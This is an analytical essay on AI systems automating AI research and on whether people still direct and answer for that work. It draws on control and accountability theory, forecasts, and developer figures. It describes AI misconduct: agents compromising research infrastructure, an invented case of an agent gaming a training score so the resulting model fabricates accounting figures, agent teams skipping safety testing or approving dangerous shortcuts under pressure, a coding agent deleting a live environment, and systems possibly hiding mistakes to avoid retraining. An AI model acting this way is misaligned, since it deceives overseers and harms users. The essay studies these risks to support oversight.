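# Humans as spectators of AI development: who directs, and who answers for, research done by AI

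## How AI came to do AI research, and the claim that people now only watch

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have practised it in some form since about 2023, and each generation of models has done tasks that the previous one could not. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a trend that could end with an AI system designing its own successor.

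Some observers conclude that people are becoming spectators of AI development instead of directing it. They expect that people will still start projects and read the results, but will no longer steer the work in between, and that nobody will be able to answer for it. This view combines separate claims about how much of the work AI does, how much of it people can follow, what it takes to direct something, and what it takes to be answerable for it. Some of these claims could be right and others wrong, so it helps to begin with the work itself.

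### How a company makes a frontier model

Suppose a company wants its next model to be better at long accounting tasks. Someone has to decide that this goal deserves staff and computing time that could go to other goals. A researcher then thinks of an idea, perhaps a new kind of practice problem, and designs an experiment to test it cheaply on a small model. Engineers write the code and gather the data.

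Training comes next, starting with pretraining, in which a new model learns to predict text from a very large amount of it. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Someone has to watch throughout, because runs crash and machines fail. The team then tests the model for ability and for dangerous behaviour, tries to work out why it did well or badly, and writes up the findings. Executives decide whether to scale the approach up, drop it or release the result.

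Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty AI research and development tasks in six groups. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which applies the list to the company's own staff, the groups are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. They form a loop, since what a team learns in one round shapes what it tries in the next, and a failure at any point can hold up the whole process.

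*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser division, separating the research scientist's tasks (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, ranking ideas, allocating computing power) from the research engineer's (writing code, monitoring runs, fixing bugs, collecting data). AI took on the engineer's tasks first.

### What passed to AI, and in what order

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding changed at the company. From 2021 to 2023, people there wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any technology firm. From 2023, they asked chatbots for short snippets of code and pasted them into their text editors. In 2025 they began using agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. These coding agents edited code directly, sometimes whole files. By 2026, agents ran the code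 themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. People had gone from typing code to pasting it, then to reviewing it, and then to saying what it should achieve.

Anthropic compares this to a career. A new employee receives an exact instruction, such as to repair a broken button. A more experienced one receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, and that it has reached the middle stage of this career. People still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and Claude remains much worse than they are at choosing goals.

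Some of the work handed to AI is less visible than coding. Companies use language models on a massive scale to grade other models' outputs when filtering training data, doing safety training and marking solutions to problems. One employee of a frontier developer told Toner and colleagues about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than one person could have built. This work arguably bears more on who directs AI development than coding does, because graders and environments determine what the next model learns to do.

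OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents into the six categories. In January 2026, the output was mainly code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, and agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. Attendance fell at the office hours that some teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output.

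That last finding is weaker evidence of human direction than it looks. A decision about what to research may take a paragraph, while the code that carries it out runs to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of agents' output even if they had begun to influence plans a good deal. How often people had to step in is better evidence. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

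In the same September 2026 post, OpenAI announced that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants to have an automated researcher by March 2028. This system would also work under human supervision, but according to Fortune (2026) it could set its own research questions. AI would then be doing work in the "decide" group, which people have so far controlled.

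Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects course and approves. At level 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are quite subjective. The scale still helps to locate the dispute, because people who describe humans as spectators doubt that approval at level 4 means much once there is a lot of work to approve.

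### The idea of a machine that designs its successor

The idea of AI doing AI research is much older than the technology. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one (Good, 1962). Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

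The ability to design better machines does follow from the definition. The explosion does not. It needs each generation to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going, and Good simply wrote that it would "unquestionably" happen. (In fairness, Good also called the paper speculative and offered no blueprint.)

Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In the paper's most famous line, he called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often drop this condition, as Gizmodo pointed out, but it means that even in 1965 the plan for control relied on what the machine told people about itself.

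Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later popularised the term recursive self-improvement, meaning that an AI system designs and builds its own, more capable successor without human involvement. Anthropic states that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. The remaining gap may matter less than it seems to the question of who directs research, because people could lose control of the work well before they stop taking part in it.

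### What a 2025 workshop agreed on and what it could not settle

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, brought together people from frontier developers, government, academia and civil society for a private meeting that lasted a day and a half. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, is the report of that meeting.

Participants agreed that frontier developers already used their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them, and most expected the practice to grow. They thought human oversight of the research would probably decline as it grew, because researchers already had trouble fully understanding the outputs of AI systems, automated research would produce fewer results in a form people could read, and competition would leave less time to read them. They also broadly agreed that an explosion of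 the kind Good described is possible and warrants preparation now, though their views on its likelihood varied widely.

Where automation leads was another matter. Toner and colleagues found participants talking past one another because they had different models in mind:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing fraction of the work. A boost of perhaps 20 per cent becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold, and bottlenecks give way. Human involvement and understanding drop towards zero.
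- **Fizzle.** Automation rises in the same way, but research effort buys too little further improvement to keep the process going, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some activities and cannot do others, so the others set the pace.
- **Expanding pie.** As AI takes over old tasks, progress keeps demanding new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly, research would speed up only tenfold, because people would still take as long as before to do the remaining tenth. In the explosion model, *p* rises towards 1 and the limit on the speedup disappears. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will remain unable to do some of the research.

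People most clearly become spectators in the explosion model. They could also become spectators in the fizzle model, since research might become largely automatic even if its results disappoint. In the other two models, people stay closely involved. But they can be the slowest part of a process without directing it, as a reviewer with a thousand changes waiting might be.

Participants had no agreed way to tell from the evidence which model of progress is right. Someone who expects fast progress points to the growing share of tasks that AI can do. A sceptic answers that those tasks are the ones that are easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means that progress will stall sooner. The sceptic's evidence can be disputed too. In 2025 a sceptic could cite the trouble models had with using a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expected fast progress could reply that better software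 tools would soon fix it. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for high-level research work (having ideas and setting strategy), and warned that data on it might not appear until shortly before full automation.

### The spectator argument

Behind the word "spectators" stands an argument with four premises:

1. People delegate more and more of the work of AI research to AI systems.
2. Human capacity to review that work does not grow in step.
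3. Approving what one does not understand is not directing it.
4. Nobody can properly answer for what they neither understood nor could have changed.

If all four hold, people direct a shrinking part of AI development, and for the rest there may be nobody who can properly answer.

Measurement could disprove the premises about delegation and review, but it cannot by itself settle the other two, which concern what it means to direct research and to answer for it. The head of a drug company, for example, approves trials whose statistics she does not understand, yet most people would say that she directs the company. A defender of the argument will reply that she can question her statisticians, and that automated research may leave nobody in that role.

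The premise about answering is also narrow. It covers only people who neither understood the work nor could have changed it, so someone who did not understand the work but could have stopped it is still answerable for it. People currently have that power. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release after agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

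The cases below test each premise. Company measurements and an outside assessment bear on delegation, experiments and computer-checked mathematics bear on review and understanding, and laws and proposals bear on accountability. In every case it matters who set the aim, who could understand the work, who could stop it, and who must answer for it and to whom.

### How far delegation could go

In *Automating AI Research*, the Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) estimated a chance of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement, and a 30 per cent chance for 2027. Clark was writing in May 2026 and relied on public evidence. The best score on SWE-Bench, a test that uses real problems from software projects, had risen from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. AI systems could complete, half the time, tasks that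 take a skilled person about 12 hours, up from about 30 seconds in 2022.

Clark's main argument is that AI could push itself forward without great originality, only more slowly. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer, the network design beneath today's language models, are rare. The rest of the time, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, repair it and scale it again, and AI already does much of that routine. Clark did not give a higher figure for 2027 because AI had not shown transformative creativity in research as of May. Unlike the rival camps at the CSET workshop, he also said what a missed forecast would mean. If nothing has happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the present technology has some fundamental deficiency.

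In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The largest reason for the change was an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, from which they inferred that progress there was already 1.7 times as fast because of AI. In even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4 per cent.

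A swing of that size on one report calls for some caution. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Their past forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75. Progress then began to run ahead of their forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) shows that one forecaster had already moved the expected date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

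Neither milestone settles who is in charge. A company could prefer AI researchers to human ones while its executives still choose the aims, and a system that builds its successor unaided may do so because someone asked it to.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Choosing what to investigate is not such a task. Every automated loop replaces human judgement with some signal, and the loop is only as good as that signal. On this account, many copies of one model work on tasks that something else grades, so no single thing improves itself. Without fresh variety from outside, the copies converge on the same approaches.

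Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 as evidence. Researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but failed at choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle the question and recognising when to start over.

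This is good evidence about the models in the experiment but weaker evidence about their successors. It does not refute Clark's argument, because agents that cannot choose a hypothesis can still do most of the work if most of it is routine. If Salvaggio is right, people will have to go on choosing the questions, but that does not mean they can understand the answers.

### Whether people can keep up with the work

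The journalist Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, thinks that they will not. She argues that the companies intend this outcome. They want AI systems to do most of the work of improving AI, leaving people to read experimental results, review AI-written reports and check that the agents are still on task. There is not enough human attention for the number of agents the companies hope to run. Piper pictures a head of research who has barely finished one report on the next generation of models when another arrives, each describing lines of research that no expert understands and written by an AI that nobody is sure they can trust.

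Much of Piper's evidence is the companies' own statements, which are strong evidence of what they intend but weaker evidence of what they will achieve. She describes the automated researcher as planned for the following spring, but the OpenAI post she quotes gives the date as March 2028. OpenAI also concedes in that post that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and says that people still set its research priorities.

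Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much more text AI agents could produce than researchers could read. Ten thousand agents, each producing about a thousand tokens (short pieces of text) a second, would produce about 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand full-time researchers reading 250 words a minute would read about 10⁸ words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth as much. If the number of agents grows with the world's computing capacity, at 3.3 times a year, the agents would produce about a million times as much as the researchers could read after four years.

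One objection is that nobody supervises research this way now. The head of a laboratory doesn't read every thought the staff have, and most of those tokens would be working notes. Lermen grants that people would read summaries, but he worries about where the summaries come from. An automated overseer would have to compress the output roughly ten-thousandfold before anyone saw it, and people would be trusting its choice of what to leave out. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning help only while models reason in readable words, and an AI researcher might design models that don't, for the sake of efficiency. People also tend to stop double-checking a process after it has worked a few times.

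Time may also run short. In Lermen's simplest model, the rate of improvement is proportional to the capability already reached, d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, so capability grows exponentially. Computing power at AI companies has already been doubling about every seven months, and better methods have halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these are equivalent to computing power doubling every 3.7 months. A research workforce that grows more capable along with its product would be new, and the human reviewers would not improve with it. The model assumes that slow experiments, limited data and scarce hardware do not limit progress, and workshop participants disagreed about much the same bottlenecks.

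Lermen and Salvaggio both observe that AI learns fastest where a program can check the answer. Salvaggio infers that self-improvement will stall, while Lermen infers that it will continue, quickly in raw capability but slowly in alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), because nobody has a good way to score honesty or willingness to accept correction. Small alignment failures could then add up. Clark estimates that an alignment method that is 99.9 per cent accurate in each generation is about 95 per cent accurate after 50 generations and about 60 per cent after 500. Alignment research has also yet to produce an automated overseer that people could trust to summarise the work.

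## What control and accountability require

Two premises of the spectator argument concern what it takes to direct work and what it takes to answer for it, questions that philosophers and political scientists studied long before AI did any research. Control is roughly the ability to set an aim, see whether the work is following it, and change or stop the work. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. People can have either without the other. A founder who owns a whole company may control it and answer to almost nobody, and a minister may have to resign over a mistake that a junior official never told her about.

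In a hypothetical case, an executive at a frontier developer wants the next model to be better at long accounting tasks. An AI research agent finds that scores rise if it drops from training the practice problems in which records are missing and the right response is to stop and ask. A second AI, running on the same model, reviews and approves the change. An engineer signs off on the day's forty changes after receiving a summary that lists this one as "removed low-value data". Months later, customers discover that the new model fills gaps in their accounts with invented figures.

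### Tracking and tracing

An influential account of control grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep control over lethal force, and campaigners wanted that control to be "meaningful", but nobody had worked out in detail what this required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first explain why being "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to influence much. They then propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

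A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. A program trained to tell wolves from huskies failed this test. It sorted its photographs correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

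The research agent in the invented case fails in the same way. It did what the executive wanted as long as higher scores went with better bookkeeping. When they no longer did, it pursued higher scores. Its earlier good results were weak evidence of control, because until then raising the score had also served the executive's aim.

The tracking condition does not require the human's reasons to be good ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and conclude that the weapon is under human control and the commander is culpable. So if the executive had wanted the accounts finished regardless of accuracy, the same change by the same agent would have met the condition.

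Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. No one in this case meets both requirements. The invented company could easily be in the same position. The researchers who built the agent know that it sometimes chases scores, but they expect the engineer to catch this. The engineer knows that her name is on the change, but she overestimates the reviewing AI.

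The company could repair this gap by training the engineer or by requiring one of the researchers to sign. The words "in a position to understand" raise a harder problem. The engineer could probably have understood any one of the day's forty changes if she had spent an afternoon on it, but she could not have spent an afternoon on each. Whether she met the condition therefore depends on whether it applies to each change separately or to all forty together.

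Accountability also requires checks before the work starts. A pilot who relies on automatic collision avoidance should check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do, or have others check for him, and its designers should make that possible. By this standard, before agreeing to sign for any changes, the engineer should have asked how she would notice a bad one, and the company should have been able to tell her.

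### Approving, supervising and setting policy

People can control an AI system more or less closely. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) lists three common models: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. Usage varies, but in the first a person usually approves each action, in the second a person watches and can intervene, and in the third a person decides what the system may do.

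In the weapons debate, some critics insisted that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others thought that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, keep enough control even if no operator takes part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control an attack without being close to it in time or place, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to know, among much else, whether the weapon can obey the law in that battle, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

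If they are right, how closely someone is involved in the work is a poor measure of how much they control it. An engineer who approves forty changes a day would have less influence over the next model than a colleague who spent a week on a single rule that no agent may remove problems about missing records without a named researcher's consent. But the people who write rules have to foresee what can go wrong, and a rule written for one generation of agents may not cover what the next one does.

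Supervising with the power to intervene requires less foresight and fewer approvals, but it works only if the supervisor notices trouble. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that supervisors need both the understanding to see when to act and the power to do so. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. They propose combining several kinds of oversight, in which one person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another watches results over weeks and redesigns the system, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties.

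### Answering to someone

Control concerns what the work will do, while accountability mostly concerns what has already been done and requires a second party. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that the word had come to cover almost anything good about an institution, and proposed limiting it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

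The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a boss. The consequences range from a prison sentence to bad publicity. They need only be possible, and for Bovens that possibility is what separates being held to account from merely handing over information. Openness is therefore not enough. A company that posts an explanation of the invented figures on its website has been transparent. It becomes accountable once someone in particular can demand the record of the change, reject the explanation and do something about it. (Legal liability supplies some of those consequences.)

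If the AI were the actor, it could explain its change, perhaps better than the engineer could, and answer questions about it. Its developer could retrain or withdraw it, but it is much less clear that the AI would then face a consequence in the sense that a person does. If the engineer instead has to explain why the problems disappeared from the recipe, she will probably ask the agent. The forum would then receive the agent's account of its own conduct through a person who cannot easily check it.

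### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. With ordinary products, people answer for the part they control. If a woman burns down her house with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This rule fails when a machine keeps learning. Matthias describes an elevator system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The owner did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the system would learn. In the most extreme form of this development, the programmer creates "a machine that programs itself".

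Supervision does not help when the machine knows more than its supervisor or acts too fast. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, since with enough experts nobody would need the program. A company that automates research because it has too few researchers has the same problem if a researcher must check every change. The research case is also more complicated because the agent's change went into the training of another learning system, whereas the elevator's learning affected only the elevator.

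*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues instead that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias partly concedes both claims. He accepts that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, and that society already uses insurance and taxes to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

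The argument is weak where it moves from "could not have predicted this behaviour" to "is not responsible for it". A dog's owner cannot predict a particular bite, but she knows that dogs bite. Likewise, anyone at the invented company could have known that an agent pursuing a score may damage whatever the score leaves out, even though nobody could have named in advance the problems the agent would drop. A gap in responsibility remains when the kind of failure is new, which may happen more often if agents start to devise their own methods.

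### Many hands, some of them AI

Accountability is also difficult when too many people could be blamed. Bovens, who credits the idea to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, calls this the problem of many hands, and describes an organisation's conduct as "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Committees and individual staff all handle a policy, and the people who wrote it often leave before anyone sees how it turned out.

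Bovens describes four ways for a forum to respond. It can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each person in proportion to their contribution. He considers the last the most morally adequate, but automated research makes it the hardest to apply. In the invented case, the agent devised the change and the second AI checked it, so a proportional judgement would assign the people only small shares of responsibility, which together would not account for the whole harm. A forum that wants a full answer would have to turn to the company or its head.

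AI systems can also leave responsibility to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. Agents in teams tested the assembled program less often, and when they saw harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these habits accounted for most of the gap.

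Review by dedicated reviewers, the programmers themselves or the manager did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was giving one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and having the manager write down what safety required. These results come only from Claude models, on tasks designed to have conflicting goals. They also vary a good deal. When the task was to build a news recommender, Mythos Preview's teams did almost as well as its single agents, and the agents' habits explained less of the gap.

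AI approvers may also yield to group pressure. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models passed at least 93 per cent of tests in which a single teammate pressed them to take a dangerous shortcut or hide misconduct. In larger teams, pressure from several teammates made unsafe approvals more common. The second AI's approval in the invented case is therefore weaker evidence than a colleague's signature, particularly if its only task was to check one change and no agent was responsible for asking what the finished model would do.

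### Blame falls on the nearest person

When no one is clearly responsible for a failure, people tend to blame whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

Elish studied two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps during a partial meltdown because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and managers had skimped on maintenance, but early headlines blamed human error. In 2009 an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three pilots had flown mainly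 aircraft that they monitored more than they steered. Airbus was already replacing those sensors on that model. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, and the autopilot had not failed by the standards of its certification.

A close reading of two accidents, mostly through American news coverage, cannot establish how often this happens. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to its software and manufacturer. The technicians could not have known of the fault, and the harm became public only after months of inquiry. Elish expects crumple zones after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator seemed able to act. The invented figures came to light slowly, which makes blame less likely to fall on the engineer, but her signature makes it look as if she could have prevented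 them.

Amazon has already had a dispute of this kind, over a 13-hour outage in its cloud division in December 2025. The outage came after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which relies on the Financial Times, the agent determined that it needed to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon blamed user error and called AI's involvement a coincidence. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that by user error Amazon meant misconfigured access controls. It also says that the company's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and that Amazon made peer review mandatory only after the incidents.

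Amazon's explanation may well be accurate, since people set the permissions. But "user error" is a narrow description of the failure, because a second reviewer might have prevented it and someone had decided not to require one. Fortune reported in March 2026 that internal documents had at first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, the reference was gone by the time of the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for.

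### How people direct experts they do not understand

The obvious reply to the spectator argument is that people often direct experts whose work they do not understand. The head of a drug company may be unable to follow the statistics of her own trials, and ministers and patients are in a similar position. A patient decides whether to have an operation without being able to judge the surgeon's technique, and nobody thinks that medicine has escaped human control as a result.

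Democracies delegate authority on a large scale, from voters to representatives, from representatives to ministers, and from ministers to civil servants. Bovens shows that accountability runs back along the same chain. Nobody in the chain has to understand everything that the people below them do. Such arrangements seem to work because of a combination of aligned incentives, rival experts, sanctions and time, and these carry over to AI to different degrees.

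A surgeon's incentives mostly match her patients' interests. She probably wants them to recover, and she certainly wants to keep her licence. An AI system has whatever aims its training gave it, and in the invented case its incentive was the score. Developers have more influence over an AI system's aims than any hospital has over a surgeon's character, but they cannot yet reliably confirm which aims their training has produced.

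Consulting rival experts works better as a check on AI research, if a company is willing to do it. A second medical opinion is valuable because the second doctor has different training and no stake in the first one being right. A model from another developer might offer more of this independence than a copy of the same model, which offers little. The choice of model also matters. Wu and colleagues tested models that took over a session in which a weaker model had cheated or falsified a record, and found that Gemini 4 Argon passed 98 per cent of the tests and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64 per cent. However, a company may not want to show its training recipes to a competitor's model, and human experts can review only a small part of the work.

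Sanctions work largely because people expect them. Bovens notes that officials adjust their policies in advance to avoid a bad verdict. Nobody knows whether the prospect of retraining or withdrawal influences an AI system similarly, or whether that would be good, since a system that acted to avoid retraining might hide its mistakes. Sanctions on the company and its managers still work as before, and give them a reason to check the system's work.

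Time is probably the largest loss. A minister can wait for an inquiry, a patient can usually wait for a second opinion, and a surgeon builds up a record over decades. A frontier developer may replace its model within months, and the new one has no record. One advantage of AI is that a company can give the same agent the same task, with a fault planted in it, a thousand times and log everything the agent does. This testing could replace years of reputation, provided the agent behaves the same way at work.

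Ordinary delegation shows that people can direct experts without understanding their work. But when a surgeon operates on a patient, other surgeons understand the operation and can tell the patient, a tribunal or a court if it went wrong. A narrower claim is more defensible, namely that people do not direct work that only the AI understands.

### Responsibility for choosing to delegate

Another reply holds that whoever chooses to delegate is responsible for the result, regardless of what they understood. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and cannot afterwards blame the coin. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but she is responsible because she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive. By the same reasoning, whoever allowed agents to edit training recipes is responsible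 for the invented figures.

This closes much of the responsibility gap. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up learning machines, but a frontier developer can choose which decisions its agents may make. The reply also protects the engineer, since she did not choose the pace of forty changes a day or the use of a second AI as reviewer.

This reply holds only as far as the person could foresee what would happen, so a driver is not responsible for a crash if someone secretly drugged her tea. An executive who relied on careful but mistaken tests falls somewhere between that driver and the drunk one. She can explain why she delegated but not why the agent dropped those problems, so a forum could punish her and still learn little about how to prevent a repeat. Being responsible for giving up control is also different from having it. The drunk driver is to blame for the crash because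 she had made herself unable to control the car. The reply is therefore a good answer to the worry that nobody can be held responsible, but it doesn't show that anyone is directing the work.

### Five questions

Five questions apply to every case of automated research, and these accounts help to say what a good answer to each would be.

1. Who set the aim? It should be a person's aim, and the work should follow the aim itself as well as the score that stands in for it. The executive set one, and the agent followed the score.
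2. Who could understand the work? This need not be the person in charge, but it has to be someone besides the AI that did it, with enough time to look. One of the researchers could have, if anyone had asked.
3. Who could stop it? A power to stop the work is of little use to someone who has no way of noticing a reason to use it. The engineer could have refused to sign, but all she had to go on was "removed low-value data".
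4. Who must answer for it? The answer should be whoever had the duty and the power to prevent the harm, who may not be the person nearest to it. Here that is mainly the executive and the company.
5. To whom? There has to be a forum that can question the account, judge it and impose consequences. The engineer has a manager. Whether the company has to answer to anyone outside depends on the law and on how much outsiders are able to find out.

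## Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does

Whether people are delegating more and more AI research to AI systems can partly be measured. In June 2026 Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* gave figures on code, staff productivity and research judgement. In September the company added an index that grades how far AI automates each kind of research task. OpenAI has also published figures, and researchers outside both companies have begun to run tests. Nearly all of this evidence suggests that AI's share of the work is growing fast, but much less of it concerns decisions about the direction of research.

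### Code and productivity

Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code, based on the lines in its production codebase that its records attribute to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more, but their figure also includes scripts and experimental code.

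The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that, the other 20 per cent would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more code than they did then, and one employee quoted in the essay had written none for about five months. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's work and that the remainder includes code generated by other software. Claude's true share is therefore probably above 80 per cent.

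Even so, the share of code is a poor guide to how much faster the company works. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her week writing code and the other half deciding what to build, testing it and talking to colleagues. If Claude did four-fifths of the writing instantly, she would be only about 1.7 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. A post from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, similarly guessed that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code.

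Anthropic uses the eightfold figure near the top of the essay, as its one example of AI speeding up AI development. It doesn't warn until much further down that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic cites this as work that would not otherwise have happened. It adds to the company's output, but it doesn't measure how much faster the company does work it would have done anyway.

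In a March 2026 Anthropic survey, 130 employees from its research teams estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases in such a question and because METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The respondents also had to imagine working without tools that many of them used every day.

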